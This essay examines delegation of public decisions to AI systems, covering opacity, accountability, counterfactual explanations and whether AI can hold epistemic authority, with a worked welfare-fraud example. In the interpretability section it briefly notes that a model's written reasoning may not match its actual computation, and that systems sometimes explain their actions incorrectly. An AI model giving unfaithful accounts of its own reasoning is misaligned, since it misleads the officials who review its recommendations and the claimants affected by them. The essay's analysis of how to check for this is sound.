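# Epistemic authority and democratic accountability when decisions are delegated to AI systems

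## What is handed over when an AI system helps to decide

Public bodies, courts, hospitals and employers increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems when making decisions about people, such as who keeps a benefit, which patient a doctor sees first, or which applicant gets an interview. Delegation means handing such a decision, or part of the work of reaching it, to an AI system. It ranges from advice that a person may ignore to decisions that no person reviews. Philosophers ask when people should believe a machine's judgement, and whether being right entitles anyone to decide. Lawyers, auditors and psychologists have more practical concerns, mainly who is accountable for the outcome and whether the people in charge catch the machine's mistakes.

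The Council of Europe's treaty on AI defines "AI system" broadly, as Bergamini (2026) notes in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*. The term covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which may be predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. That includes both a chatbot that summarises a letter and a program that stops a pension. Schneider and Weber (2024) observed in *AI‑based decision support systems and society* that such systems had recently moved from research into use, so that machines could now make decisions that people used to make.

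### A welfare office

A hypothetical welfare office pays a monthly benefit to 10,000 people. Some claims are fraudulent, but the office cannot investigate everyone, so it installs a system that flags claims as probably fraudulent. An official then decides whether to stop payment. One flagged claim belongs to a cleaner who did nothing wrong. Her recorded income doubled in March because her employer paid February's wages late.

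The office can give the system more or less of the work.

| Degree of delegation | What the system does with the cleaner's claim | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Puts her payroll record next to her claim form | Payment continues |
| Score | Rates the claim 87 out of 100 for risk of fraud | Payment continues |
| Recommendation | Advises the official to stop payment | Payment continues |
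| Default | Schedules payment to stop in ten days unless the official cancels | Payment stops |
| Decision without review | Stops payment and sends her a letter | Payment stops; no official has the case |

Information, scores and recommendations are forms of decision support, in which a person formally decides. Under a default, the system's output takes effect unless an official objects. The official can still formally overrule it, but a payment can stop simply because a backlog or a week of sick leave kept the official from reviewing the case in time.

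Real tools do not always fit neatly into one row. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next action that staff should consider in a case. According to the Home Office's account in the *Decision notice* (2024) of the ICO, Britain's information regulator, staff accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either. Accepting one does not start the action, because somebody must still enter it in the casework system. On this account, the tool plainly belongs with recommendations. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents on the same tool. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have longer to change a rejection. The group argues that this pushes staff towards accepting.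 It certainly makes accepting easier, which moves the tool some way towards a default. We would need officials' acceptance rates to know how far it changes what they do.

### The same official, with less influence

In every row of the table but the last, the same official has the power to stop the cleaner's payment. The rows differ in how much the outcome depends on the system. One way to test this is to ask whether the official would still have stopped the payment if the system had scored the same claim 12 instead of 87. The system has no influence if the official's decisions never change with the score, however prominently it appears on the screen, and the system is making the decisions if they always change with the score, even if the official signs them.

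The system can also gain influence before the official opens a file. Suppose it flags 200 of the 10,000 claims and the official examines only those. Even if the official ignores the scores, they will find fraud only among those 200 claims, and only those 200 people will have an official going through their bank statements.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag possible fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. New claimants can ask for an advance on their first payment, and the model identifies requests that carry a high risk of fraud. According to the DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025), each of those requests goes to an employee "who reviews all available and relevant information" and then approves or declines it. The department calls this human decision the ultimate safeguard. It also acknowledges, as Civil Service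 World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported, that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals. A careful employee can correct a wrong referral, but the applicant will still have been examined because of the model's output.

US officials have tried to write this difference between form and substance into a rule. Under federal policy, an AI use counts as "high-impact", and needs extra safeguards, when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, access to a job or a public service. Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office, explains how to apply the test to hiring in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memo that otherwise urges agencies to adopt more AI. He writes that the inquiry is "functional, not formal", so an output can be a principal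 basis even where a human formally approves the result. He applies much the same test to drafts, summaries, recommendations and scores, which is whether the official read the underlying documents and whether those documents would have led to the same result. An official fails the test by approving outputs without reading the record, or by giving written reasons for turning an applicant down that merely restate the system's.

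Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI rules, criticized the test in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, saying that whether an output is a principal basis "can be really hard to tell". She would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. The earlier rules had covered systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, and the change of wording affected which uses were labeled high-risk. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compared the government's published lists of AI uses for 2024 and 2025 and found 32 uses that had lost their high-risk label, including tools for triaging threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Friedler's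 question is much easier to answer, but it would cover nearly everything, including the payroll record on the welfare official's screen. Kupor's question addresses what matters, but the evidence for answering it comes from files that the officials write themselves.

### Three complaints

Suppose the cleaner learns that the office has stopped her payment. She can make three complaints, and winning one does not mean she wins the others.

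She can say that the system was wrong, but its accuracy is harder to judge than it looks. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in an official register of algorithms, reports that the model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random sample. This comparison doesn't show how many of the flags are right. If 2 in every 100 claims at the invented office are fraudulent, a random sample of 100 will include about 2 of them, and 100 claims flagged by a system three times as good will include about 6. The other 94 people it flags are honest. Such a system may well be useful if a flag only means that somebody takes a second look, but a flag would be a terrible reason to stop payments by default. The DWP also measures the model's effectiveness by comparing what its staff decided about the model's referrals with what they decided about the random sample.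 If staff know which requests the model sent them, and let that influence their decisions, the model will look more accurate than it is.

This complaint relies on the idea of epistemic authority. A source has epistemic authority for you on a question when it is so much better placed than you to answer it that you have reason to accept its judgement over your own. This authority is always relative to a particular person and a particular question. The system might have it for the official on which of 10,000 claims to review, but it hardly has it for the cleaner on whether she cheated, since she knows when her employer paid her.

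Or she can say that the office had no right to decide her case this way, even if it got the answer right. Political authority is the right to make decisions that bind others, which is different from being right about what to decide. An official with the legal power to stop benefits keeps that power even when mistaken, and an accountant does not gain it by being perfect at spotting fraud. Democratic legitimacy is what makes an exercise of public power rightful among citizens who are political equals. Parliament may have given the office the power to stop payments, but people can still dispute whether sorting claimants by a score that no legislator has seen is a rightful use of it.

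Finally, she can ask who answers for what happened. An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a tribunal or a parliamentary committee, that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Here the official may point to the score, the office may point to the official, and the supplier may point to a contract clause that describes the output as advice. All three had some part in the decision, but the tribunal may find nobody who can explain it.

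### Rules, learned models and agents

The oldest way to automate the welfare office's work is to use a written rule, such as flagging any claim where recorded income rises by more than half in a month. An official can read the rule, see why it flagged the cleaner's claim, and object that it works badly for people who are paid late. IPIC is also rule-based. The Home Office told the ICO that the tool involves no training and that each of its business rules includes or excludes cases on set conditions. Even when officials can read a rule, the people it affects may not be able to. The ICO let the Home Office withhold details on the grounds that migrants could use them to evade immigration controls.

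Developers derive a learned model's rule from past cases instead of writing it themselves. They take cases whose outcomes they know, and a program adjusts a large set of numerical weights until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The office then applies the same weights to new claims. The DWP's model learned from historical claimant data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. A referral records someone's suspicion, so a model that learns from referrals can pick up the habits of the people who had those suspicions. Brookings points out that when an ordinary database query gives an odd result, administrators can trace the logic step by step, whereas the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit may be difficult to explain or even to reproduce.

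A risk score is a single number that estimates the same thing for every claim, and the office can check thousands of these scores against later findings. Language models, by contrast, learn from very large amounts of text and produce text. An agent is a system, nowadays usually built around a language model, that works towards a goal through a series of steps, such as opening files, looking up records and drafting letters.

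The US tax agency, the IRS, is starting to use the two kinds side by side. Learned models already look for anomalies in tax returns and help to identify those with a high risk of fraud or identity theft. In November 2026 an IRS official, Jim Clifford, described a pilot for the next stage (Bracken, 2026, *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*). An agent would read and summarise what the taxpayer sends in, "build a case" and pass it to an employee to decide. Clifford called this clerical work and said that people would always make the judgements.

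The two are harder to separate than that suggests, because choosing what goes into a case is already a large part of judging it. Suppose the cleaner sends the welfare office twelve pages, one of them a letter from her employer about the late wages. An official who is given only a score has to read the pages, but one who is given an agent's summary may never learn that the letter exists. To meet Kupor's standard, the official would have to read the twelve pages herself, which would take up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

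The OECD's survey-based study *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that risk-scoring tools are typically made for one purpose and introduced through formal procurement or development. General-purpose chatbots, however, are open to anyone with an account, and public servants sometimes use personal accounts without approval. An office can therefore end up delegating part of its work without anyone having decided that it should.

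### How far public bodies have gone

In the OECD's survey, 35 of 36 governments use AI. Thirty-one use it to support internal processes, 27 to support public services, and only 13 to support policymaking. Fifteen use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, to write reports or summaries that inform decisions. Fewer countries have checks in place, with 14 requiring a risk assessment before a system goes live, 11 auditing systems afterwards, and 6 keeping a public register of algorithms. The survey covers 2023 and 2024 and leaves out Germany and the United States. It counts a country the same whether it has one chatbot or several hundred models, so it shows how many governments use AI better than how much each one uses it.

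The White House budget office compiles an inventory of AI uses from US federal agencies' own reports. It lists 3,611 uses for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half of these, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). GovExec puts the growth since 2024 at 105 per cent and Brookings at 69 per cent, because they start from different totals for 2024. Neither growth figure deserves much weight, because the inventory includes plans, pilots and retired systems and omits the defence department and parts of the intelligence community. FedScoop also found that NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 mainly because the agency reported more fully.

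Brookings found that agencies classed 445 uses of AI as high-impact, and that more than 85 per cent of those already in operation lacked some of the required information on safeguards. At the Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions and disability benefits, 17 uses, about half of those it listed, supported service delivery and benefits processing.

Counting systems can also understate how much is delegated. The Department for Work and Pensions had deployed one machine-learning model by October 2025, with four more in development and testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). That model screens requests for a type of payment that the department made 1.4 million times in 2024–25.

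In the British and American fraud cases a person still makes the formal decision, but it is less certain that agencies can keep paying for that person. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said staffing cuts had made a human in the loop "untenable" and that tools would have to do the work and report back. He meant government work in general and, in Will's account, did not single out decisions about claimants. He added that agents should have minimal privileges, and that an agency should let them run without a person only if it manages risk well and has analysed and secured its networks. At the same event Ajay Phogat, an official from US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view, saying that if you give a gun to a child, "you are still responsible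 for the consequences".

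## Opacity: what cannot be examined, and by whom

The cleaner cannot press any of her three complaints very far without finding out how the office reached its result. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in science, defined opacity as a relation between a process, a person and a time. The common description of AI systems as "black boxes" instead makes it sound like a property of the machine alone. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* sets out Humphreys's two definitions. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", meaning roughly everything in it that bears on whether to accept the result. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her ever to know them all. Humphreys thought most simulations were essentially opaque to humans, because the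 computations are too fast and complex for anyone to follow.

On this definition the welfare office's system can be clear to its developer and opaque to the official. It can also become opaque again when the supplier installs a new version, because some of what the official had learned about its behaviour no longer applies. San Pedro argues that opacity also comes in degrees, since one person can know much less about a system than another even when neither knows everything. Degrees matter because Humphreys's wording requires knowledge of every relevant element. Hardly anyone has that knowledge of anything, including their own decisions, so on a strict reading nearly everything in the welfare office, with or without computers, is opaque to everyone.

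It is more useful to ask which missing element a person needs. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) points out that many kinds of explanation can be legitimate, and that for many people a model's learned parameters are the wrong thing to look at. The cleaner would learn nothing from a file of ten million weights. She needs to know which record counted against her, while an auditor needs to know how often the system flags honest people and whether it flags some groups more than others.

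### Four sources of opacity

Sometimes a model is opaque because it is complex. It may combine thousands of details about a claim, each with a small effect that depends on the others, so a developer can read any single weight and still not see why the total came to 87. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) notes that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps behind a language model's output in real time. Publishing the model would not help much, because no one can see how it reached its result. The office could switch to a simpler model, if one works about as well, or hope for better tools for studying complex ones.

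People disagree about how much such tools could ever reveal. Müller's *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes cases where analysts do not know what a system does from cases where they could not possibly know. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) takes the pessimistic view that any system using neural networks is opaque in principle as well as in practice, but accepts that many narrow applications of AI are barely opaque.

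Secrecy is a different kind of opacity because somebody does know how the decision is made. Müller calls this shallow opacity, meaning that the institution could find out its reasons and give them, but doesn't. Migrants, for example, cannot see all the written rules in the Home Office's immigration tool. Disclosing the rules would quickly fix this. Where there is a real danger that people will game the rules, an office can show the rules in confidence to an auditor or a judge to check, but the claimant still has to trust that person's word.

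Even when an office publishes everything, most claimants and most officials lack the expertise to interpret a model's technical documentation. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* suggests that better regulation and education can reduce both secrecy and lay people's difficulty with algorithms. But a course in statistics would do little to help a claimant who has ten days to save her benefit. She needs an adviser from outside the office who can read the documents for her.

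The way people talk about a system can also hide how it works. Müller imagines a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", which leaves out whoever chose the data and drew the line between acceptance and refusal. A department may misinform legislators in the same way if it describes an output as advice and its officials follow it 99 times in 100. Even warnings about opacity can add to it. *Rational Opacity* (Marwala, 2026) describes public decisions that no one can fully explain, "not the engineers who built them". That may be fair for some systems, but an office could use the same words to avoid discussing a list of rules. Offices could fix most of this by saying plainly what the system's output estimates, who set the cut-off and who signs the decision letter.

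Removing one kind of opacity often exposes another. If a court orders the supplier to hand over its model, the claimant's lawyer may receive millions of weights that no expert she hires can interpret.

### What a doctor can know from an opaque system

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that a system nobody can make transparent may leave its users without knowledge even if it is nearly always right. In their example, a doctor relies on an opaque system to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will come back. He has evidence that the system is reliable, and this time its output is correct, but they conclude that he still does not know the patient's risk.

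The argument depends on an old idea about luck. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the one moment when it shows the right time has a true belief about the time, but doesn't know the time. Many philosophers explain this with a safety condition, which says that you know something only if your belief, formed the way you formed it, could not easily have been false. Applied to the doctor, the argument runs roughly like this:

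1. AI systems can malfunction, even if they are reliable overall.
2. Because the system is opaque, the doctor cannot check whether this output is one of its mistakes.
3. So, from the doctor's perspective, his belief about the patient could easily be false.
4. A person does not know something that could easily be false from their perspective, at least when the stakes are this high.
5. So the doctor does not know the patient's risk.

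The step from 2 to 3 and the principle in 4 both depend on the words "from the doctor's perspective". Under the usual safety condition, a belief is safe if the system would have been right about this patient in all similar circumstances, whether or not the doctor could check it. Schmidt and colleagues therefore use their own version, Safety*, which they apply relative to the doctor's perspective and despite his evidence that the system works. But the doctor usually can't check the machine that measures potassium in a blood sample either, so the same reasoning would imply that he never knows a patient's potassium level, which few people would say. Anyone who wants to keep the conclusion about AI and avoid the one about potassium has to find a difference between the two machines.

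Opaque AI may well differ from other medical tools that doctors use without understanding how they work. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* describes a dispute about this. The philosopher Alex John London argues that opaque AI is not so different from the rest of medicine, where doctors often use treatments whose mechanisms nobody understands, and that rigorous testing is frequently a better guide than theory. His critics reply that people often expect a drug trial's results to carry over to other settings, whereas an AI model can perform much worse when the data change, even at another hospital in the same city. A blood analyser usually still works after such a move. If a doctor relies on the AI system at a second hospital where nobody has tested it, his belief could easily have been false, so it fails every version of the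 safety condition.

The argument is therefore strongest when the system is used under conditions in which it wasn't tested, and its opacity keeps the doctor from noticing. Testing at the second hospital would remove much of the danger without making the system any less opaque. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends a similar position, called computational reliabilism, which holds that the reliability of the process can justify a belief in an algorithm's output even if the believer has no access to the steps.

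The doctor may also be right to act without knowledge. Doctors routinely treat patients on probabilities, and a well-tested estimate of the risk of recurrence is useful even if it falls short of knowledge. But he should be careful about telling the patient that he knows.

### Experts are opaque too

Patients cannot follow most of their doctors' reasoning, but it is still reasonable for them to accept it, often when their lives depend on it. Ross (2022) uses this in *AI and the expert* to argue that opacity alone doesn't rule out relying on a machine. She thinks people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, and that other signs might do instead.

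Ross starts from the philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 argument that laypeople can rationally accept an expert's conclusion even if they have not done the inquiry, are not competent to do it, and cannot judge the evidence. She adapts this into conditions for using opaque AI where it could do serious harm. These require that neither humans nor transparent models have done the task on the scale proposed, that no transparent model practically could, and that nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available. A system that meets these conditions is only a candidate for use, because its benefits must still outweigh the harm from failure and from leaving the task undone.

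These are strict conditions, and Ross says many systems already in use may fail them. The welfare office's system would probably fail, since a written rule can sort 10,000 claims in seconds and the office could easily test whether the rule sorts them as well as the opaque model does. Ross quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that she had not yet encountered a high-stakes decision that required a complete black box.

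Ross's comparison is weaker on how anyone finds out which systems are experts. Patients trust doctors partly because licensing boards vouch for them and can revoke their licences. Those boards include other doctors, who can follow reasoning that the patient can't. With a complex model, there may be nobody who can follow the reasoning, so a licensing body for AI would have to judge systems by their results. Results take time to collect, and Ross admits that opaque AI has a short and chequered past. She suggests that training epochs might stand in for years of experience, though she calls any such idea highly speculative. An epoch is one complete pass through the training data, so a model trained for a thousand epochs has processed the same cases a thousand times. That is a poor substitute for a thousand new patients whose outcomes somebody checked.

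Ross's suggestion about agreement is more promising. When most independent experts agree, laypeople have some reason to believe them, so she proposes building several opaque models with different designs and different data and checking whether they give the same answer. Making the models independent enough would be hard. Five models trained on one department's fraud referrals could all give the same answer about the cleaner for the same bad reason.

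Agreement also gives an official no reasons to weigh. *Critical Engagement*, a paper on AI in healthcare, argues that transparency allows doctors to treat a model somewhat as they would a colleague, by weighing the reasons for its judgement and revising their own. Patients can often manage without those reasons, because they mostly need a reliable result. The official handling the cleaner's claim is in the doctor's position, because the official's job is to judge it. Ross's comparison therefore fits people who receive an answer better than it fits professionals who have to make the decision. She partly accepts this, and wants people to stay involved to make value judgements and watch for bias.

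### A letter that gives one reason

An office can explain something about a single decision without explaining the whole model. A counterfactual explanation states that if a particular fact in a person's data had been different, the system would have given a different output. Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, based this idea on sensitivity, a condition philosophers have placed on knowledge, which requires that you would not believe something if it were false. Staff can look for such an explanation without opening the model by altering a record, running the claim again and checking whether the result changes.

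Suppose the office handling the cleaner's claim uses a scoring rule that is simple enough to write down. Every claim starts with 20 points. A change of address in the past year adds 12, and an employer that reports its payroll late adds 10. Each per cent by which the latest month's income exceeds the claimant's usual monthly income adds 0.45 points. The office stops payment at 80 points. The cleaner moved house in the autumn, her employer reported its payroll late, and her recorded income rose from its usual £1,000 to £2,000 in March, so her score is 20 + 12 + 10 + 45 = 87. The office writes to tell her that payment would have continued if her recorded income for March had been £1,840 or less.

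This explanation is true and helps her. She learns that her March income mattered, realises what has happened and sends in her employer's letter about the late wages. But payment would also have continued if she had not moved house (a score of 75) or if her employer had reported on time (77). The office chose one of at least three correct explanations. She also cannot tell from the office's letter that the late wages counted against her twice, as income and as late reporting, for a total of 55 of her 87 points.

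She also does not learn whether the rule is any good. To judge that, she would need to know how many people with a doubled month turn out to be honest, why the threshold is 80, and why moving house should count. She could easily win her money back without changing the rule for the next person whose employer pays late.

### Pamuk's alternative

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that counterfactuals have a deeper problem than missing information. She grants that a correct one gives people more power to get what they want, but argues that it also gives the state more power over them. They cannot question the advice, and if the outcome matters enough they have little choice but to follow it. She imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what they must do to get their child back. The requirement might be as small as turning up on time for appointments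 or as drastic as moving home, and the parents could not find out why it would help. Parents who comply also make the system more accurate, which makes it harder to reform.

Social workers already set such conditions. Pamuk replies that parents can argue their case with a person, and that a person's conditions are more likely to make sense to them.

An alternative is to publish how the model works. Developers often do this with a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the original and shows which inputs contributed most to a result. Pamuk objects that the surrogate may not match the original, that somebody has to choose which parts to represent closely, and that most people can't interpret the result without help. That help comes from experts, often at the companies that design the tools, and giving it gives them power over officials as well as the public. She argues that transparency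 therefore makes people dependent on technical experts, whereas counterfactuals make them dependent on the state and its system. She still thinks transparency is useful, but only alongside some other check on those experts.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has been unusually open about the system that gives its staff a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report that a child is in danger. The county published much of its data, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher observe the screening centre. Experts still disagree about whether the tool is fair. Its designers reported that it reduced racial bias, while other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions and said that only the staff's mistrust of the scores had softened those disparities. Pamuk objects that the debate has stayed among experts, and that county officials have not defended their goals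 in a public forum that could reach the families most affected.

She wants officials to give a system-level justification instead, explaining to the public why they set the system up, what they designed it to optimise, how well it does so, and who gains and who loses. In the welfare office's case, a minister would have to defend the 80-point line. If 94 of every 100 people the system flags are honest, as in the earlier calculation, then stopping payment on every flag would take money from nearly 16 honest people for each fraud it caught. Anyone can understand that figure without knowing how the model works, and can judge it by standards of fairness that go beyond what the law requires.

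Pamuk's best evidence comes from Britain, where the pandemic led the government to cancel A-levels, the exams many students need for university, and use an algorithm to assign grades. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had their grades cut most. If officials had only told each student what would have raised their grade, nobody would have seen this pattern. Instead, the government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with past years, so the public could trace the damage to those choices. Protests followed and two senior officials resigned, although by Pamuk's account the algorithm was legal.

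The case is less convincing as evidence about machine learning. As Pamuk acknowledges, the A-level algorithm did not use it, and people could easily understand that their school's past results would affect their grade. The algorithm also affected a whole year group at once, whereas benefit claimants lose their payments one at a time and may never discover that others have lost theirs in the same way. Pamuk concedes that her proposal depends on an engaged public, effective ways to punish officials and a political culture in which accountability tends to work.

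The proposal would still need experts. Somebody has to calculate how many honest people the system flags, and a citizen who doubts the minister's figure will need a statistician. But experts would decide less, because the public would choose the standard and the statistician would only report whether the system meets it. Other critics think Pamuk asks for too much. She cites the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, who hold that administrative decisions do not need an intuitive link between the inputs and the result. She allows that they may be right under existing law, but says that democratic accountability requires more.

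I find none of these objections fatal, but a justified system can still get a case wrong.

 

Even if the minister persuades everyone that the rule is fair, the cleaner still has no money, and to get it back she needs to know about March. A counterfactual provides that information, so the office should give both kinds of explanation. The public may also approve of a rule that is harsh on people it dislikes. Another of Pamuk's examples is a US programme that uses AI to review foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and revokes their visas. Officials reportedly revoked 1,400 in its first month and a half. Foreign students cannot vote, and an openly defended policy against them might be popular. Pamuk leaves violations of rights to the courts, but a student who goes to court needs the reasons for the decision in her own case.

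### What researchers could see by late 2026

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a neural network's internal computations as well as its outputs to work out what happens inside it. They have had some success with small models. Given the words "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a coin to", a language model should continue with "Anna". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how researchers broke this ability down into a circuit, a group of components that work together. Some detect the name that occurs twice, some suppress it, and others copy the remaining name into the answer. But most of the detailed work covers small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests, and explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, is still far from explaining how a leading model reasons or plans.

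Researchers can partly examine much larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that by mid-2024 a technique called the sparse autoencoder could extract features, internal patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts, from models with billions of parameters. A welfare office might use such methods to look for signs that its model represents claimants' nationality, even though nobody entered it. Finding the pattern would not prove that the model used it, so researchers would have to alter the pattern and see whether the recommendations changed. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss, and they count false confidence from partial understanding among the risks.

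Many language models also write out their reasoning, which is far easier for an official to read than a map of features. However, this text is also an output of the model and may not match the computation that led to the recommendation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) discusses cases in which systems acted correctly but explained their actions incorrectly, and treats these as a kind of luck, much like reading the right time from a stopped clock.

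An office can still check some of what a model writes. Suppose an agent goes through the cleaner's twelve pages, recommends stopping her payment and writes that it took her employer's letter into account. A log of the files it opened will show whether it retrieved the letter. If it did, staff can remove the letter and rerun the case several times. An unchanged recommendation might mean that the agent ignored the letter or gave it too little weight, so they should also try adding a bank statement that settles the matter in her favor. If the recommendation still doesn't change, the office has good reason to stop using the agent for such claims, even if nobody can explain what went wrong inside it.

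## Epistemic authority: when to accept a system's judgement over one's own

With checks like these, an office can find out when to stop using a system. But a doctor may still disagree with a system that has passed every check. She thinks a lump on a scan is harmless, the system classifies it as cancer, and it has a better record than she does on scans of this kind. She can't find a mistake in either judgement, and she has to decide while the patient waits.

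Philosophers worked out most of the possible answers with human advisers in mind. They mainly disagree about whether someone who accepts that a system is the better judge should set aside their own view or weigh it together with the system's.

### What makes a source an authority

On a belief-based account, such as Alvin Goldman's, an epistemic authority must hold beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. On a functional account, such as Rico Hauswald's, it only has to be in a better position than you to supply reliable knowledge. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes both accounts and notes that some people resist the idea of an artificial authority because current systems do not meet the belief-based test.

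Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022) offers a hybrid definition. A source is an authority for you on a subject, at a given time and for a given purpose, if you correctly believe that it is able and prepared to help you achieve that purpose, and if it has this ability because it is in a substantially better position than you. A charlatan therefore does not qualify, however much his patients trust him. Neither does an excellent system that nobody at the hospital has heard of, or a brilliant specialist who refuses to answer questions. For a program, we can take "prepared" to mean that somebody has set it up to answer the doctor's kind of question.

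An authority must also be substantially more reliable than the person who defers to it. In Jäger's example, one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, and we would not normally call the first an authority for the second. How big the gap must be depends on the subject and the stakes. Authority can also lapse. Linda Zagzebski, the philosopher behind much of the current debate, imagines a doctor whose advice has always been sound but who one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should then stop treating her as an authority on medicine.

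An authority is someone better placed than you to judge a subject, whereas an expert has to meet a threshold that is the same whoever relies on them. For Goldman, an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people, and a very substantial number of true ones in total. A grandmother who explains to a small child how fish breathe is an authority for the child but not an expert on fish. An expert who cannot explain anything to laypeople may be an authority for none of them. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that people can also rely on experts without believing them on their authority. A judge, for example, might treat an expert's report as one piece of evidence among several.

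A system that reads mammograms could be an authority for a family doctor but not for a radiologist who reads them better than it does. A claim that AI "outperforms doctors" is of little use to either until they know which doctors it outperformed.

### Whether an AI system can qualify

Lange thinks some AI systems are already epistemic authorities. They give people reliable advice, and on some narrow tasks they make fewer errors than human specialists. Their users depend on them much as laypeople depend on experts, often without being able to follow the reasoning. Lange answers the objection that these systems have no beliefs by saying it seems compelling that some of them already serve as authorities, so we should give up the definition of authority that requires beliefs. This is a little quick, because a defender of that definition can say that people are relying on a very good instrument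 and wrongly calling it an authority.

*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) reports that Hauswald redefines an authority as anything that indicates the truth strongly enough that you should believe what it indicates. Bell objects that this reduces authority to reliability and would make tree rings authorities on the age of trees. He would keep the human concept of authority and treat an AI system as if it were a human witness where the comparison helps. For example, someone choosing between two systems can look at their track records and biases much as she would with two experts.

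Bell's tree-ring objection matters little in the doctor's case, because she has to decide what to believe about a lump and mainly needs to know how reliable the system is compared with her. The objection matters more when people want something from an authority that a tree can't provide, such as an answer to a follow-up question.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that an AI system can be an expert, because expertise requires understanding and accurate predictions are not enough for that. According to Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, this understanding includes recognising that something is true, appreciating why its truth matters and being able to act on it. Ferrario and colleagues accept, however, that a person who successfully makes a system part of her own thinking forms a hybrid with it that can be both an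 expert and an authority. According to a summary from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, the system alone can have only weak authority, in certain contexts.

Understanding is useful in practice because a doctor who understands why a tumour looks as it does may notice when a scan is unlike any the system has processed. But a doctor and system together can do worse than the system alone if the doctor overrules it in the wrong cases. A hospital has to measure whether a particular pair deserves more trust than either member.

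### Instrument or expert

Ross compared opaque systems with human experts, whom patients reasonably trust without following their reasoning. Éloïse Boisseau criticises such comparisons in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026). She disputes the idea that, because experts and AI systems are both somewhat opaque to laypeople, laypeople should trust both in the same blind way. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori reply that the comparison was meant to prove only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also think AI may be a new kind of case, in which the same thing can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

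Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, describes how scientists used to take a measurement and then draw an inference from it, whereas instruments that learn now do some of the inferring. This blurs the line between instruments and agents, though Žliobaitė does not attribute agency in any strong sense to the systems.

The doctor would still have to accept the system's output if it were called an instrument, just as she already accepts a thermometer's reading over the feel of a patient's forehead. The label might change how she checks it. She can question an expert about his reasons, but she tests an instrument on cases where she already has the answer. A thermometer also relies on well-understood physics, so she knows why it should work in the next ward. With a learned model she may have only its past results, and Duede, writing about deep learning in science, argues that past results alone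 cannot justify believing that a model is reliable. That seems too strong for a hospital that keeps testing the model on its own patients, but it is a fair warning to one that bought a model because of results from somewhere else.

### Should AI defer to medicine?

Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that medical AI should submit to the authority of medical practice. They start from the work of Dylan Popowicz, who thinks that a doctor's authority comes from the method of inquiry she has mastered. She knows what counts as a good reason for a diagnosis and how to answer a medical question. She can also help a patient choose a treatment, a choice that depends partly on what the patient values.

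According to one argument, doctors form hypotheses and test them to find causes, while machine learning looks for correlations in large amounts of data, and a model cannot check its outputs against anything beyond that data. The argument's conclusion is that AI cannot be an authority in medicine as long as doctors want to know why something is so as well as that it is so, and that it should instead be one of the doctor's tools.

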